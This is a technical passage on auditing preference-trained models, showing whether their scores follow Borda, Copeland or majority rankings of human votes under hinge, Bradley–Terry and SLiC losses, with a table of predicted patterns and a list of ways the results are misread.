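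For prompts with three or more responses, the auditor computes the Borda and Copeland rankings from the votes and looks only at pairs that the two rules order differently. Including the other pairs would inflate the model's agreement with both rules. With about 100 such pairs from separate prompts, the share on which the model follows Borda has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. A more precise test gives each response to a prompt a free score, fits these scores to the votes under each candidate loss, and checks which resulting list is closest to the model's. For the unpenalised hinge, this fit is the small linear program described earlier.

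Finally, the auditor checks pairs on which everyone agrees. Under the earlier assumptions, the hinge may tie such a pair but never reverses it, so a reversal suggests shared features, unequal sampling or training labels that differ from the audit votes. Trained networks rarely produce exact ties, so the auditor can treat a pair as tied if its score gap stays within, say, a tenth of δ when the developer retrains the model with different random seeds. If a response's score varies widely between seeds, the hinge may have several optimal solutions for that prompt.

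### The pattern each rule predicts

The table gives predictions for free scores and equal comparisons. The first column of predictions applies to prompts with two responses. The other columns use the five voters above and the profile where 51% of people rank c > b > x > y and the rest rank b > x > y > c. An equals sign means a tie.

| Training | Gap as the majority grows | Five voters | 51% profile |
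|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, every vote, weak penalty, long training | jumps to δ, then flat | a = b > c | b > c = x > y |
| Hinge, every vote, strong penalty or short training | proportional to the lead | b > a > c | b > c > x > y |
| Bradley–Terry, every vote | follows the log-odds | b > a > c | b > c > x > y |
| Hinge, majority labels, weak penalty, long training | jumps to δ, then flat | a > b > c | c > b > x > y |
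| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | jumps, then flat | a > b > c | c > b > x > y |

A flat curve can thus come from either the hinge or majority labels, and only the prompts with several responses can show which. On prompts like the five-voter example, b should consistently score above a under Borda, and a above b under Copeland. Under the unpenalised hinge, the gaps should be small and their direction should vary from prompt to prompt. If a and b each lead about equally often but the gaps are large, none of these rules fits, which would suggest that something else, such as style, is driving the scores.

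Copeland and Kemeny give the same order in both examples. To tell them apart, the audit needs majority cycles, like those in An and colleagues' simulations.

### Ways to misread the results

Undertraining and a strong penalty are easy to confuse because both produce a Borda ranking. An auditor can tell them apart by comparing saved checkpoints. In an undertrained model, the score gaps keep widening from one checkpoint to the next, and more training could change the ranking. If a penalty is limiting the gaps, they will have stopped growing and the Borda ranking will last. The gaps also stop growing when the learning rate falls to zero, so the auditor may have to resume training at a constant rate to be sure of the cause.

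Response length can outweigh the effect of votes in models that use summed log-probabilities. If each token has a log-probability of about −1, a response with 15 extra tokens starts 15 points behind, while the margin in SLiC-HF is only 1. Log-ratios remove this initial difference, but small changes still add up. An increase of 0.05 per token over 200 tokens comes to 10, which is the whole margin when β is 0.1. People often disagree about length itself, so vote shares may also differ systematically for longer responses. The auditor can repeat the plot using only pairs of similar length. Dividing the score by length is less suitable for a model trained on sums, because the loss did not act on the divided score.

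SLiC's cross-entropy term can also distort the gaps. When the preferred response is also the text being imitated, as in Chen and colleagues' table of training forces, this term keeps raising the response's probability after the hinge term stops doing so. A model trained with a hinge loss can therefore show gaps well above δ on split pairs.

Unequal numbers of comparisons can change the Borda ranking (see the background section), so the auditor should weight each opponent by its frequency in training, as Halpern and colleagues do in their definition of the Borda score. Equal weights can make a model that follows Borda look as if it doesn't.

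Near-duplicate responses have the same effect. With the five voters, Borda puts b first with a net score of 0.8 to a's 0.4. If we add three paraphrases of a that people like exactly as much as the original, a stays at 0.4, but b now loses narrowly to four versions of a and drops to 0.2, so a ranks first. An auditor who merges the paraphrases before counting would expect b to win and wrongly conclude that the model follows the majority.

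Too few votes can make split pairs look unanimous. If 60% of people prefer one response, four random voters all agree about 16% of the time. In a dataset with equal numbers of 60–40 and 90–10 pairs, nearly one in five of the apparently unanimous pairs would really be 60–40, and the rest would be 90–10. Mixing them flattens the plot of gap against vote share, so a model trained with Bradley–Terry loss can look like one trained with hinge loss. Even 20 identical votes are compatible with up to about 14% dissent at 95% confidence, so a few apparent violations of unanimity don't prove a fault.

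*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) studies how well any method could detect a reversed label from a single judgement, given the true Bradley–Terry gap and even odds that the label was reversed. The lowest possible error rate is 1/(1 + exp(|gap|)), which equals the minority's share of the vote. Even the best method would be wrong 40% of the time on a 60–40 pair, so an auditor with one vote per pair has to collect more votes before judging how the model treats disagreement.
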